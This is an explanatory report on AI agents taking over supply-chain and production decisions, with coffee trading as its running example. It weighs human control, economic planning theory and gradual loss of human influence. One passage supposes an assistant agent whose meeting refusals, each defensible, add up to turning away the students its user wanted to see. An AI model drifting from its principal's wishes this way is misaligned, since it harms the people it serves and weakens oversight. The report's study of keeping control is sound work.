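# AI Agents Running Supply Chains and Planning Production, and Whether Humans Keep Control

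## Which decisions AI agents could take over, and what control over them means

A supply chain is the sequence of firms and steps that turns raw materials into goods in a buyer's hands. Software already estimates sales and proposes orders, while planners, buyers and shipping clerks correct the estimates, negotiate and sign agreements. An AI agent is software that can go beyond estimates and proposals, pursuing a goal by taking actions such as placing an order or accepting an offer. Today's agents are usually built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

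Researchers have proposed supply chains run by software agents since the early 2000s, though industry was slow to adopt them, as *Will bots take over the supply chain?* (2021) noted. Early agents mostly followed hand-written rules and fixed message formats. Newer agents, according to *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026), can work from ordinary language, break a broad goal into tasks and operate other programs to carry them out, and companies such as Walmart already use them to negotiate with some suppliers. If such agents came to run most production and distribution, how much control people kept would depend on which decisions they had handed over, how completely, and across how many firms at once.

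### From the shelf to the farm

Coffee is a good example because its trade is old and well documented. *The Coffee Guide*, the International Trade Centre's handbook for the business (Bozzola, Charles and colleagues, 2021), traces the bean from farmer to processor, exporter, importer, roaster and distributor. In reverse order, from the shelf back to the farm, this chain involves seven decisions.

In a supermarket, a program often estimates next week's sales from past sales, and a planner adjusts the estimate for events such as a promotion or a closed road. An agent would make these adjustments too, and would watch for unusual changes in sales. Trumpler and colleagues count this among the tasks that firms can delegate, while people check how the agent interprets events and define the objective, which is the quantity the planner or agent has to maximise or minimise.

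To turn a forecast into an order, the planner also weighs the stock in the back room and the lead time, the delay between placing an order and receiving the goods. The roaster who supplies the shop makes the same decision in larger quantities. Green (unroasted) coffee commonly travels by the container, and a 20-foot container holds up to 21 tons. Even efficient exporters such as Brazil and Colombia need up to three weeks from sale to have coffee available in Europe. At each of these steps, an agent would work out the quantity and send the order itself.

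Choosing a coffee supplier depends partly on how the coffee tastes. Standard grades can sell on a written description, but Bozzola and colleagues say that better coffees mostly sell on samples, which the buyer's staff roast and drink. After a few good deals, buyer and seller may agree on a "type", a quality that usually only they know, and stop exchanging samples for each sale. An AI agent could compare far more offers than a human buyer can on price, certificates and delivery record, but for flavour it would depend on scores that someone else enters. The understanding behind a "type" is local knowledge, which is what people on the spot know about their own circumstances, and much of it is never written down.

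Agents could also negotiate price and contract terms. Standard contracts cover the routine conditions and leave quality, quantity, price and shipping period to the parties. The parties may agree on a flat price or only on a differential, which is the gap between this coffee's price and the futures price (the exchange price for delivery in a later month). With a differential, one side chooses later when to fix the total price. Bozzola and colleagues warn of a "fixation trap", in which a trader keeps putting off that decision while the market moves against them. They recommend setting a stop in advance, which fixes the price automatically once a deadline passes or the market reaches a given level. So traders already sometimes leave this decision to a rule. An agent would also negotiate the terms and choose when to fix the price. Since accepting a firm offer within its time limit makes a binding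 contract, an agent with authority to accept could commit a roaster to a shipload in seconds.

Most coffee contracts split the choice of route between the seller and the buyer. The seller books space on a ship and arranges the loading, while the buyer pays the ocean freight and so negotiates the rates. An agent would compare the full cost of getting the coffee to the roasting plant through different ports and shipping lines, and rebook when a line cancels a sailing.

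An AI agent could match payment documents and release funds easily enough, but deciding whom to trust is harder. An exporter who does not know the buyer can ask for a letter of credit, which is a bank's undertaking to pay against an agreed set of documents. A mistake as small as a misspelt word can hold up the money. When the exporter and buyer have traded for years, the exporter may simply post the documents and wait for payment. Trust also matters earlier in the supply chain. InterAmerican Coffee (2025), an importer, describes exporters who pay farmers before delivery, so somebody must judge which farmers will deliver.

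Coffee farmers must decide whether to plant more trees. A new tree takes at least about three years to bear fruit (Ghoshray, 2021), so the price that prompted the planting may have changed by the first harvest. *Record high coffee prices result in new coffee farms* (Smith, 2025) reported an International Coffee Organization forecast that planting in response to record prices could raise world supply over the following three years. The world has about 12.5 million coffee farms, about 95% of them smaller than five hectares, and little besides prices, credit and government policy coordinates what their owners plant. An AI agent might advise a farmer or screen loan applications for a bank. A full planning system would set how much land each region uses for coffee.

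These decisions differ widely in how quickly people discover mistakes. A company can spot a bad order within days and correct it with the next one, while a bad planting decision takes years to notice and years to undo. Companies will probably hand over the frequent, measurable decisions first, but success with those is weak evidence that AI agents would handle the others well.

### How much, and across how many firms

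Delegation comes in degrees. In the mildest form, the agent advises and a person decides. In the middle form, the agent acts within limits that people set. Some of these are guardrails, which are fixed limits, such as a spending cap, that something outside the agent checks. In the fullest form, the agent also sets the plan and the limits.

Gieger and Metzger (2026), in *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience*, recommend the middle arrangement. They argue that companies should decide in advance when an agent may act alone, when a person must approve and when a case should go up to a manager. (Metzger works for SAP, which sells business software of this kind.) They expect staff to check the agent's proposals at first, and the agent to gain autonomy as the system builds up a record of their judgements. A firm can therefore move from one degree of autonomy to the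 next without formally deciding to.

Control also depends on how an agent's formal permissions are used. Trumpler and colleagues distinguish authority, the decisions that an agent may make, from autonomy, how independently it makes them in practice. A planner who approves two hundred proposed orders in a morning keeps the formal authority, but in practice the software makes the decisions. They think that fixed levels are too coarse and propose a continuous score for each task, so the three degrees here are used for convenience. In the five-level scheme that they adapt from earlier work, the agent takes over more at each level, from carrying out tasks to interpreting the goal, but "goal ownership" is defined as staying with people throughout. Even so, an agent that interprets a goal such as "keep customers supplied at a reasonable cost" decides nearly everything important.

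Scale is a separate question from degree, and the two combine.

| | One firm | A chain of firms | A whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system advises | Software proposes a shop's coffee order and a planner approves it | Retailer, roaster and exporter receive one shared forecast and each decides alone | A government publishes recommended output for each industry, which firms may ignore |
| The system acts within limits | An agent orders coffee up to a spending cap | Each firm's agent orders from the next firm's agent, under caps that each firm sets | Agents do the buying and selling at most firms, and prices still link the firms |
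| The system sets the plan and the limits | An agent chooses the range, the budget and its own caps | One system schedules purchases, ships, roasting and stock for all the firms | One system allots land, ships and labour among coffee and everything else |

Central planning, at the bottom right of this table, does not follow from automated ordering, at the top left, although people sometimes argue as if it did. A supermarket that automates all its ordering still takes the price of coffee from a market and its objective from its owners, and if it orders badly, its customers can shop elsewhere. Central planning means deciding from one point what is produced and where it goes, so the planner has no outside market to consult and customers have no competing shop to turn to. The planner must decide whether a hillside grows coffee or maize, which depends on what people want as much as on logistics.

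In the middle cell of the right-hand column, every firm runs its own agent without any overall plan. That would still be a market, but Gieger and Metzger warn that firms using similar data and logic could all rush for the same suppliers and transport at once. The difference in scale between a supply chain and a whole industry is also sometimes small. Bozzola and colleagues report that the five biggest coffee traders control half of the market. If all five bought the same system, one piece of software would be used across much of the world's coffee trade without anyone having chosen to plan it.

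### What it would mean to stay in control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, in which many governments agreed that people should keep such control but few could define it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the most influential philosophical account, which was meant to apply outside the military too. It argues that having a person "in the loop" is not enough, because that person may only press a button when a light comes on, without the information or options to do anything else.

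Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven replace it with two necessary conditions. One, which they call tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons for acting and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Whether a system meets this condition depends on what it would do if the facts were different. If a retailer refuses to buy coffee picked by forced labour, its purchasing agent tracks that reason if it would drop an exporter on evidence of forced labour and keep the same exporter if there were none. Good results alone do not establish tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies very well but turned out to be detecting snow in the background. A coffee agent that based its orders on biscuit promotions might likewise order the right amount for months because coffee sales happened to rise and fall with the promotions,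 then order the wrong amount in the first week that they did not.

The other condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and the same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for it. In the paper's military example, the programmers know the weapon's limits but feel no responsibility for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. The same gap arises if a software vendor's engineers take the place of the programmers and a supermarket's head of buying takes the place of the commanders.

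The account requires that the reasons be human but deliberately leaves open whose reasons count, and it allows that a system under meaningful control may serve bad ends. This matters for coffee because the shopper wants a low price, the farmer a high one and the retailer a margin, and only about a tenth of the retail value stays in the exporting countries. An agent could track the retailer's reasons perfectly without tracking anyone else's.

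Tracking and tracing are also hard to check directly. A later paper on applying them, *Meaningful human control* (2021), describes them as high-level requirements that still lacked general properties for putting them into practice. For production and distribution, this report relies largely on three more concrete tests.

Direction means that outcomes follow what people want and change when their wishes change. It extends tracking from moral reasons to ordinary preferences, and from the system's behaviour to what ends up on the shelf. Any claim about direction must specify which people it refers to.

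Intervention means that someone with the authority and understanding can see a decision and change or stop it in time. It builds on tracing but requires more, because an engineer who fully understood the system three years ago may satisfy tracing yet be unable to help when an agent is buying the wrong coffee.

Reversibility means that people could run the activity without the system, with no more expense or disruption than they could bear. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven have no such condition. Their closest example is a pilot who is "locked-in" by an aircraft's automatic systems and unable to do what he ought, but they use the example to ask whether he should have checked the aircraft beforehand, which is a question about blame. For a supply chain, the lock-in itself is the worry, because a whole population may depend on the service.

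A company can pass the intervention test and still fail the reversibility test. Suppose a supermarket manager may legally switch off the ordering agent at any hour, and can see and cancel any order before it goes out. But the company let its planners go four years ago, nobody has kept up the supplier contacts, and without the agent the shelves would be bare within a week or two. This also weakens the manager's power to intervene, because she can correct single orders but everyone knows she will not switch the agent off. The "learning loops" that Gieger and Metzger recommend, in which a system records what dispatchers and buyers know, could move a firm toward the same position if the dispatchers and buyers then leave.

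People can lose control over where an agent's actions lead even if they approve every step. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) imagines an assistant agent that declines meetings for the head of a research group. Each refusal has a sensible reason, but over a week the agent mostly turns away students, whom she would have wanted to see. Similarly, a coffee buyer could approve fifty purchases, each the cheapest acceptable lot that day, and discover at the end of the year that the company no longer buys from the small cooperatives it meant to support. Checking single actions more closely would not have helped in either case. Baum and colleagues conclude that before the agent starts, people must state its purposes, its boundaries and when it should call in a human, then review its actions as a whole and revise those instructions.

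A company can also have direction without intervention. An agent that locks in coffee prices in fractions of a second may do just what the roaster wants, year after year, though no one could have stopped any particular trade. Whether that is tolerable depends on what one bad trade would cost.

All three become more complicated when many companies rely on agents. One retailer could probably go back to spreadsheets and telephone calls while the exporters, carriers and banks around it carried on. If all of them had dropped the old methods together, the retailer's fallback would be of little use, because the other companies would have no staff to take its calls.

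Theory can show what follows from stated assumptions about planners, markets and preferences, and experiments can isolate causes in small artificial supply chains. Neither establishes what happens in a working company. Company records and surveys cover real operations, but mostly as the companies choose to describe them. Case reports, especially of breakdowns, show that something can happen and how, but not how often.

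## Theory: whether a machine could plan an economy

Economists have argued for a century about whether one planner could direct a whole economy. Such a planner would face three obstacles. Computing the plan is a huge task, because an economy has millions of products and the right quantity of each depends on the others. The people who do the work have much of the necessary knowledge, and the planner would have to get it from them. And someone has to choose the objective, because plans can't be ranked without one. Faster computers help with the computation, and AI may help with the knowledge. Choosing the objective is not a technical problem, so it would remain even if engineers solved the other two.

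### The socialist calculation debate

The debate began with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, in which the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises (1920) imagined a state that owns every factory, mine and machine but lets people trade their rations. Mises accepted that planners could learn something about what consumers want from these trades. If people regularly swapped five cigarettes for one cigar, for example, planners could see how highly consumers valued cigars and adjust production.

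Mises argued that socialist planners could not work out what each method of production costs. The state would own all the goods used to make other goods and never sell them, so they would have no market prices. His example is a choice between using a river for electricity and extending a coal mine. The two projects use different materials and different kinds of labour over many years. A private investor would reduce both to sums of money, but the planners would have two long lists of concrete, steel and working hours and no way to tell which project would cost less.

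Mises separated this problem from the choice of goals. He wrote that people can decide without calculation whether they prefer 1,000 hectolitres of wine to 500 of oil, because only their will is involved. They need to calculate afterwards, to find the cheapest way of getting what they chose. He also admitted that money prices leave things out. For example, the builder of a waterworks cannot count the beauty of a ruined waterfall in the accounts, except perhaps as lost tourism.

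The Polish socialist economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 and 1937 that a planning board could find the missing prices by trial and error. Managers of state firms would take the board's prices as fixed and keep their costs as low as possible. As Lange later summarised it, the board starts with arbitrary prices, raises a price when demand exceeds supply and lowers it when supply exceeds demand. If the steelworks offer 100 tons at the current price and factories ask for 120, the board raises the price of steel until supply and demand match. The planners would then have prices for steel and machines even though neither was privately owned. Mises's ally Friedrich Hayek doubted the managers would follow the rules. According to Jacek Kochanowicz's introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises, Hayek thought the board would need an army of controllers to check the managers' calculations.

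Hayek and the British economist Lionel Robbins also argued that nobody could in practice solve the thousands of equations that describe an economy in balance. In his 1967 essay *The Computer and the Market*, Lange wrote that this objection no longer held, because a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He described the market as a pre-electronic computing device that works slowly, fluctuates and may never settle. But he also wrote that some economic processes are too complex for any computer, and he wanted to keep the existing market in consumer goods and test the computer's forecasts against it.

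Even so, his estimate of "less than a second" was far too low for a full plan. In a foreword to Mises, the former Soviet economist Yuri Maltsev recalls a colleague's joke that computers would need 30,000 years to finish a complete and balanced plan for the next year. Computers have improved enormously since then, and the difficulty of the computation is now the least convincing objection to planning.

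Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that no planner could have all the relevant data, though he granted that a planner who did would face only a problem of logic. People hold knowledge of what he called "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which lorry is returning half empty or which warehouse has spare stock. Statistics cannot replace this knowledge, because statisticians have to group items that differ in location and quality, and those differences may affect how the items should be used. Conditions also change constantly, so a report may be out of date when it reaches the centre.

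Prices let people coordinate without sending such reports. When tin becomes scarce and its price rises, a can manufacturer uses less of it without needing to know whether a mine flooded or someone found a new use for tin. Hayek concluded that decisions should stay with the people who know the circumstances, and that they could learn what they needed to know about everyone else from prices.

### A plan for two goods

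A small example separates the three obstacles. Suppose that a workshop makes two goods. Each unit of A takes 2 hours of labour and 1 unit of steel, and each unit of B takes 1 hour and 1 unit of steel. The workshop has 100 hours and 80 units of steel. If a unit of A is worth 3 and a unit of B is worth 2, the planner has to choose quantities that

- maximise 3A + 2B,
- use no more than 100 hours: 2A + B ≤ 100,
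- use no more than 80 units of steel: A + B ≤ 80.

This is a linear programme, a problem in which the objective and all the limits are expressed as weighted sums of the quantities to be chosen. If the workshop makes only A, it runs out of hours after 50 units, worth 150; if it makes only B, it runs out of steel after 80 units, worth 160. The best plan uses up both inputs by making 20 A and 60 B, worth 180. Ordinary optimisation software solves such problems with a very large number of goods and limits, without a language model.

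The solution also gives each scarce input a shadow price, which is how much the plan's total value would rise with one more unit of that input. With 101 hours, the workshop could make 21 A and 59 B, worth 181, so the shadow price of an hour is 1. With 81 units of steel, it could make 19 A and 62 B, also worth 181, so the shadow price of a unit of steel is 1.

Shadow prices partly answer Mises. The planner has a price for steel even though nobody has bought or sold any, and people can use that price to make other decisions. Suppose an engineer proposes a third good that takes 1 hour and 2 units of steel and is worth 2.5. At the shadow prices its inputs cost 3, so she can drop the idea without looking at the rest of the plan. Lange wanted planners to use future shadow prices in this way for long-term investment, where he thought current market prices were a bad guide.

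But the shadow prices are only as accurate as the numbers that went into the programme. Suppose that the machine for making A is wearing out, so that each unit now takes 3 hours, and only the foreman knows. The plan for 20 A and 60 B then needs 120 hours, but the workshop has only 100. The best plan it can carry out is 10 A and 70 B, worth 170. A faster computer would not help the planner find this plan, because it would still be using the old figure for A. This is Hayek's problem, and the planner can solve it only by finding out what the foreman knows or by letting the foreman decide.

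The best plan also depends on the values assigned to the products. If A is worth 1 instead of 3, and everything else stays as it was at the start, the best plan is 80 B and no A. Twenty hours go unused, so the shadow price of an hour falls to zero and that of steel rises to 2. The computer solves both versions equally easily, but it cannot determine which values are right.

The planner does not need exact values. If B is worth 2, the plan for 20 A and 60 B is best for any value of A between 2 and 4. If A is worth less than 2, the best plan includes no A, so a moderate misjudgement of what people want can leave the plan unchanged or remove a product from it.

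In a market, the value of a good depends on what people will pay for it, which gives more weight to the wishes of people with more money. A planner could copy those values, count everyone's wishes equally or follow a government's priorities. Each choice sets a different objective and so produces a different optimal plan. Wishes left out of the objective have no effect on the plan.

### What changes if headquarters can learn what the manager knows

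Hayek treated the scattering of knowledge as permanent. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask what happens if advanced AI makes it temporary. They assume AI that can do all the cognitive work people do, which would be much more capable than the agents companies use today. Their model is about who should own assets such as shops and ovens. It builds on an established theory in which ownership matters because no contract can cover everything that might happen, and the owner decides what to do with an asset in the cases the contract leaves out.

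The model has a headquarters and two local managers. One example is a café chain, with two cafés that either headquarters or the managers could own. The parties first agree on who owns the cafés. Each then puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as the time a manager spends learning what her neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they produce something and divide the proceeds.

The three parties divide the gains by the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the parties could join the group. A manager's return on her effort is the sum of one third of what the effort adds when all three work together, one sixth of what it adds when she works only with headquarters, and half of what it adds when she works alone. Ownership of the café changes the last two amounts, and therefore her incentive to work hard.

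Two numbers describe the business. The coordination multiplier, λ (lambda), is the factor by which effort becomes more productive when headquarters directs both cafés together, for example by moving staff and stock between them. The autonomy parameter, α (alpha), is the share of her productivity that a manager keeps if she runs her own café without headquarters. It ranges from 0, if she can produce nothing alone, to 1, if she loses no productivity.

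Suppose that an extra week of a manager's effort adds 60 when she and headquarters run a single café together. If headquarters owns both cafés, working with it makes her week worth 60λ, and her one-sixth share is 10λ. She gets nothing from the possibility of working alone, because she would have no café. If she owns her café, her one-sixth share is only 10, but she also gets half of what she could add alone, which is 30α. The amount she gets for the three working together is the same in both cases. So central ownership gives her more reason to work if 10λ is greater than 10 + 30α, or

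λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has at least as much reason to invest when it owns the cafés. So when the inequality holds, everyone works harder under central ownership and the total surplus is higher. Central ownership can still be better when the inequality fails, if headquarters' efforts matter enough.

All this assumes that headquarters can use a café without the manager's knowledge. To represent Hayek's view, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give each manager local knowledge that only she can hold, and her café produces nothing without it. When headquarters works with only one manager, it cannot use the other café, so the pair's joint output no longer includes the gain from coordination. The manager's share under central ownership falls from 10λ to 10, while her share as an owner remains 10 + 30α. Headquarters has the same incentive either way, so local ownership is better however large λ is.

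| λ = 1.8 in every row | Manager's reward if headquarters owns the cafés | Manager's reward if she owns her café |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge can move to headquarters, α = 0.2 | 18 | 16 |
| Knowledge can move to headquarters, α = 0.5 | 18 | 25 |
| Knowledge cannot move, α = 0.2 | 10 | 16 |

AI moves a business from the bottom row of this table to the top one. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that it does this by putting knowledge into a form that headquarters can copy. AI digitises paper records, learns skills from recordings of experienced workers, and finds patterns in data that no person would have noticed. A shopkeeper may once have known better than any distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's head office can now work that out from its sales data. Once the knowledge can be transferred with the café, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

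Headquarters must also be able to handle all the knowledge it receives. If there are N managers and headquarters can process only K cafés at a time, the condition becomes λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)). With 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, λ has to exceed about 1.2 if headquarters can process all of them, 2.4 if it can process 50 and 12 if it can process 10. If λ is 1.8, headquarters has to be able to process at least 67. AI raises K, because a model can read hundreds of pages at once and look up more in a database. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that the formula relies on a strong assumption, that the gain from coordination is the same whether headquarters links two cafés or a hundred.

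The model measures total surplus, with a definition of surplus that it assumes. It does not measure whether central ownership serves customers' wishes or who gets the gains. It also leaves out how α might change. A manager who has followed instructions from headquarters for ten years will probably know less about her neighbourhood than one who had to learn about it, so she would do worse alone. Centralising would then look increasingly attractive, partly because it had made managers less able to work without headquarters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that centralisation could weaken people's incentives to invest in their own skills, but they do not build this into the model. This effect bears directly on whether centralisation could be reversed, because α is close to a measure of how well people could manage without the centre.

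### Early evidence from shops

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of centralisation in American retailing. In the 1980s, the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a program at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder said a manager's job was to carry out the plan, not to make it. Walmart linked its stores to head office by satellite from 1987, and by 1991 its system generated orders for each store while central managers chose the range of products.

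Ownership has become more concentrated too. The four largest American retailers had less than 15% of sales in the 1970s and have over 40% today. Across the private sector, the share of the top four firms in an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invest heavily in information technology tend to grow, mainly in sales rather than staff.

The two chains are good evidence that headquarters takes over decisions once it has the information. The figures on concentration are weaker evidence, because a large company can leave its shop managers a lot of freedom, and industries become concentrated for many reasons. Nearly all of this evidence predates the kind of AI in the model, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that past trends may not predict what more powerful AI will do.

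Walmart's success, which admirers of planning sometimes cite, does not answer Mises either, because Walmart plans with outside prices that the planner of a whole economy would not have. Mises made a similar point about the state-owned firms of his own day. He wrote that they could calculate because they operated inside a market economy, where they could see what materials cost and copy improvements from private competitors.

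### Whether knowledge would flow to the centre

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several forces that work against their conclusion. AI may do badly in rare situations with little data, or where a decision depends on reading someone's face. Distance can matter even if machines make every decision. For example, a rover on Mars has to act for itself because radio signals take minutes to reach it. Competition law can also keep firms apart, and licensing rules can require a human pilot or physician. They expect the limits of machine ability to shrink as AI improves, but a society can keep legal limits however capable the machines become.

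In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published discussion of their paper, the economist Avi Goldfarb disputes the assumption that the managers hold the hard-to-copy knowledge. He points out that a franchise's local routine is often already written down in a manual, while much of the unwritten expertise in marketing and supply chains is at headquarters. If AI can copy that expertise, a café owner could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a chain does, and would have less reason to join one. In the model, AI would raise α.

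Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow for this possibility but think coordination would still favour the centre where λ is high and α is low. Goldfarb replies that coordination does not require common ownership. Platforms such as Shopify provide payments, logistics and analysis to many small sellers, who still make their own business decisions. He also sees no reason to expect only headquarters to have advanced AI, since 40% of American adults under 65 already used generative AI by late 2024. But wide use of chatbots does not guarantee equal access to the most capable systems or to the sales data that make them useful, and counting sellers overstates their independence when they depend on one platform.

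The two sides disagree about what would count as decentralisation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has predicted companies worth a billion dollars with a single employee. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention this as a sign of centralisation, while Goldfarb mentions it as a possible sign of decentralisation. Such a company would concentrate wealth in one person but also let that person compete with a corporation, so the answer depends on whether one counts owners, firms or the people who take part in decisions. Goldfarb is also uneasy about using a model of café ownership to draw conclusions about socialism. This seems fair, since the model contains no planner who has to do without market prices.

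Acemoglu (2023), a Nobel laureate in economics, thinks the debate gives too much attention to efficiency. Even if AI could collect and process all the information that markets do, he writes, giving one authority so much power would be a major danger. His example is the famine of the early 1930s that killed five million Ukrainians. Stalin had enough information and deliberately used it to take as much grain as possible. The objection is about whose goals the plan serves, and a better planning system would strengthen it, because a ruler with bad aims would be better at achieving them.

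Acemoglu is also uneasy about leaving things to the market, because a few large corporations lead the development of AI and a large share of humanity might end up getting its information from the same model. Firms would then still make their own decisions, but they would all rely on one source. He therefore favours regulation to keep the economy decentralised, whereas Hayek is usually cited to argue against regulation.

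Acemoglu also doubts that AI can capture all the knowledge Hayek had in mind. He thinks current models fail where human judgement is most valuable (Fortune, 2026). Unlike his argument about power, this claim is about present systems and could soon be outdated.

### Knowledge that does not exist yet

Followers of Mises and Hayek make the more radical objection that markets create knowledge as well as pass it on, so some of what a planner needs does not exist anywhere for an AI system to collect. The Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning*, an essay that replies to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig among others, uses the Sony Walkman as its main example. Sony's surveys found no demand for a portable tape player that could not record. Its co-founder, Akio Morita, launched one anyway in 1979, over the objections of the rest of the company, and people turned out to want it. On this view, no data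 could have shown a preference for the Walkman beforehand, because the product helped create that preference.

The essay also draws on the economist Israel Kirzner, who distinguished having information from being alert to what one could do with it. In his story, a mother pays a salesman five dollars for a toy that soothes her baby, then sees that it is just marbles in a clear container. She already had marbles and a container in her kitchen but had not thought of putting them together. Similarly, a planning system might have a complete list of everyone's marbles and containers and still not combine them into the toy.

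Lange had noticed the same thing about new products, writing that the television industry created the demand for television sets. He concluded that current prices cannot guide long-term investment and that planners should use their own judgement instead. The Cosmos Institute also accepts that existing data cannot settle these decisions, but it concludes that entrepreneurs should make them by betting their own money.

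The Walkman shows that surveys can fail, but that isn't enough to prove the argument. An AI planner could also make guesses, put a few thousand odd products in the shops and see what sold. But it would have to let customers refuse them, which means keeping at least a market in consumer goods. It would also have to try many ideas that looked bad by its own estimates. When many firms compete, only one has to back an idea for it to be tried, as happened with Morita's. With a single planner, whether an idea is tried depends on how many failed experiments that planner will accept.

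The Cosmos Institute essay is less persuasive about unwritten skill. It argues that more processing power could not reproduce the judgement of a bank manager who senses that something is wrong with a borrower. But it concedes that people once said much the same about driving, and that cars now drive themselves. One reader commented that the essay's arguments explain why an economy will not become totally planned, but do not rule out one far more centralised than today's. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict something closer to this more centralised economy than to total planning.

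### Why cheap bargaining could favour markets

Some economists expect AI to strengthen markets at the expense of large firms. Their reasoning goes back to Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that firms exist because using a market is costly. A company that buys a service has to find suppliers, compare them, negotiate, write a contract and check the work. If that costs too much, the company does the job itself. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, point out that AI agents could do these tasks at very low cost. They expect that this may change what firms make and what they buy, but they do not predict that firms will shrink.

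An invented example shows why Shahidi and colleagues are right to be careful. A coffee company can pack its own coffee for 100 a ton, including 15 for managing the work. An outside packer charges 90, but finding, negotiating with and checking the packer adds 20, so the company packs its own. If agents cut that 20 to 5, hiring the packer becomes cheaper, at 95. But if AI also cuts the company's management costs from 15 to 3, packing its own coffee costs only 88, and the company keeps doing so. The outcome depends on how far each cost falls, and Shahidi and colleagues do not analyze how AI affects production costs.

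Easy bargaining can also make markets work worse. When applying for a job takes very little effort, employers receive so many applications that they struggle to pick the right person. Shahidi and colleagues expect similar congestion elsewhere. They note that many economists expected the internet to remove price differences between sellers, but it largely did not, partly because sellers found new ways to make comparison difficult.

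An agent also has to know what its user wants. People cannot always put their preferences into words, and an agent may misread the ones they do express. Shahidi and colleagues think that better models will reduce the misreading but may not help with preferences people cannot express. Agents in a market therefore face a smaller version of the planner's problem of specifying objectives. A mistake about one person's tastes affects only that person's purchases, unless millions of people use the same agent.

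Much also depends on who supplies the agent. Users who bring their own agent can have it compare offers across platforms, while a platform's agent may steer them toward whatever benefits the platform. If most people used the platform's agent, buying and selling might still look like a market even though a few companies made many of the decisions.

### The assumptions that decide between the predictions

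The café model and the Coase argument lead to opposite conclusions mainly because they rest on different assumptions about cooperation between separate owners. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, the two managers cannot form a partnership without headquarters, so they can gain from coordination only through headquarters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig justify a central hub partly by the number of links it saves. A hundred cafés dealing directly with each other would need 9,900 links, counting each direction separately, while a hub needs only 100. That saving is large if each link takes up a manager's time, but small if agents maintain the links for almost nothing. If their agents could bargain cheaply, two managers might share staff and stock as effectively as headquarters could arrange, while still owning their cafés.

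AI agents probably could not replace common ownership with contracts in every case. They can negotiate more contracts than people can, but they cannot write terms for events that nobody foresaw, and common ownership is most useful when such events are frequent. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect contracts to remain incomplete even between machines. A good test would be whether firms that use agents to negotiate start buying things they used to make, or start buying up their suppliers.

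Goldfarb's prediction is also more plausible if every café can rent the same model and get its own sales data. If only the chain has the data from a thousand cafés, local knowledge will tend to flow to the centre and little will flow back.

The kind of product probably matters too. Headquarters can have years of sales records, which contain most of the information needed to restock milk or ordinary coffee but much less about a drink that nobody has tried. So even within one company, AI could centralise restocking while many separate people continued to search for new products.

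The case for planning a whole economy from one point requires much stronger assumptions. Knowledge would have to flow to the centre in every industry, coordination by contract would have to be worse than coordination by command almost everywhere, and the planner would have to find new products without rivals to try them first. The planner would also lose the outside prices that Walmart relies on, and would have to use shadow prices based on its own estimates of what people want. These theories give little reason to expect all of this. They better support an economy in which a few very large firms plan much of production internally but still trade with one another.

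## Theory: whether human wishes would still direct production

Firms could keep trading at market prices but stop making what people want. Firms produce for whoever has money to spend, and so far those buyers have been people and the firms and governments that depend on them. Several AI researchers argue that this could change gradually, even without central planning or open rebellion by an AI system.

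### How people steer an economy now

People have four main ways to influence what an economy produces. They buy things, and a firm that makes what nobody buys goes bankrupt. They work, so they can strike, quit or refuse to join a trade they dislike. Some own land or shares, which lets them appoint directors and collect profits. As citizens, people can support laws that ban a product, tax it or break up the company that sells it.

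Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, put American consumer spending at about 70% of GDP, the value of everything the country produces in a year. Pay for labour is about 60% of GDP and has stayed near that level for over a century. In their example, a shopper can buy coffee because farmers, agricultural scientists, transport workers and baristas work, mostly for their own reasons. She can pay for it mainly because she works too.

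Some of this influence is deliberate, as when people boycott a company, but Kulveit and colleagues think most of it is unintended. People guide production just by buying lunch and going to work. They easily overlook how much depends on this because nobody has seen an economy without it.

The four channels also support each other. Wages pay for much of what people buy, and governments rely largely on taxes from people who work. If AI made human work much less valuable, that could weaken the other three channels too.

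### When firms no longer need workers

Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left the rest to people, as a calculator does the arithmetic but a person has to know which sums to do. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could do both across nearly all mental work, so people who lost one job would have no more demanding job to move into. Wages might rise for years first. In their simplified model, based on work by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages grow while automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete. Good wages while automation is still spreading would therefore be weak evidence that people were keeping their place in the economy.

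Workers lose most of their bargaining power if an employer can replace them with software. An industry that many people refuse to work for could use AI agents instead. People without wages also have less to spend, unless they get money some other way.

This could happen without any firm wanting the overall result. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose business to faster rivals. A firm can copy a trained AI system but has to train each person separately. It must also pay a clerk's minimum wage and social security contributions, while an AI agent brings few such costs. Once people expect a job to disappear, fewer train for it, which makes automation more necessary. A company could therefore run short of skilled purchasing staff before an AI agent could fully replace them.

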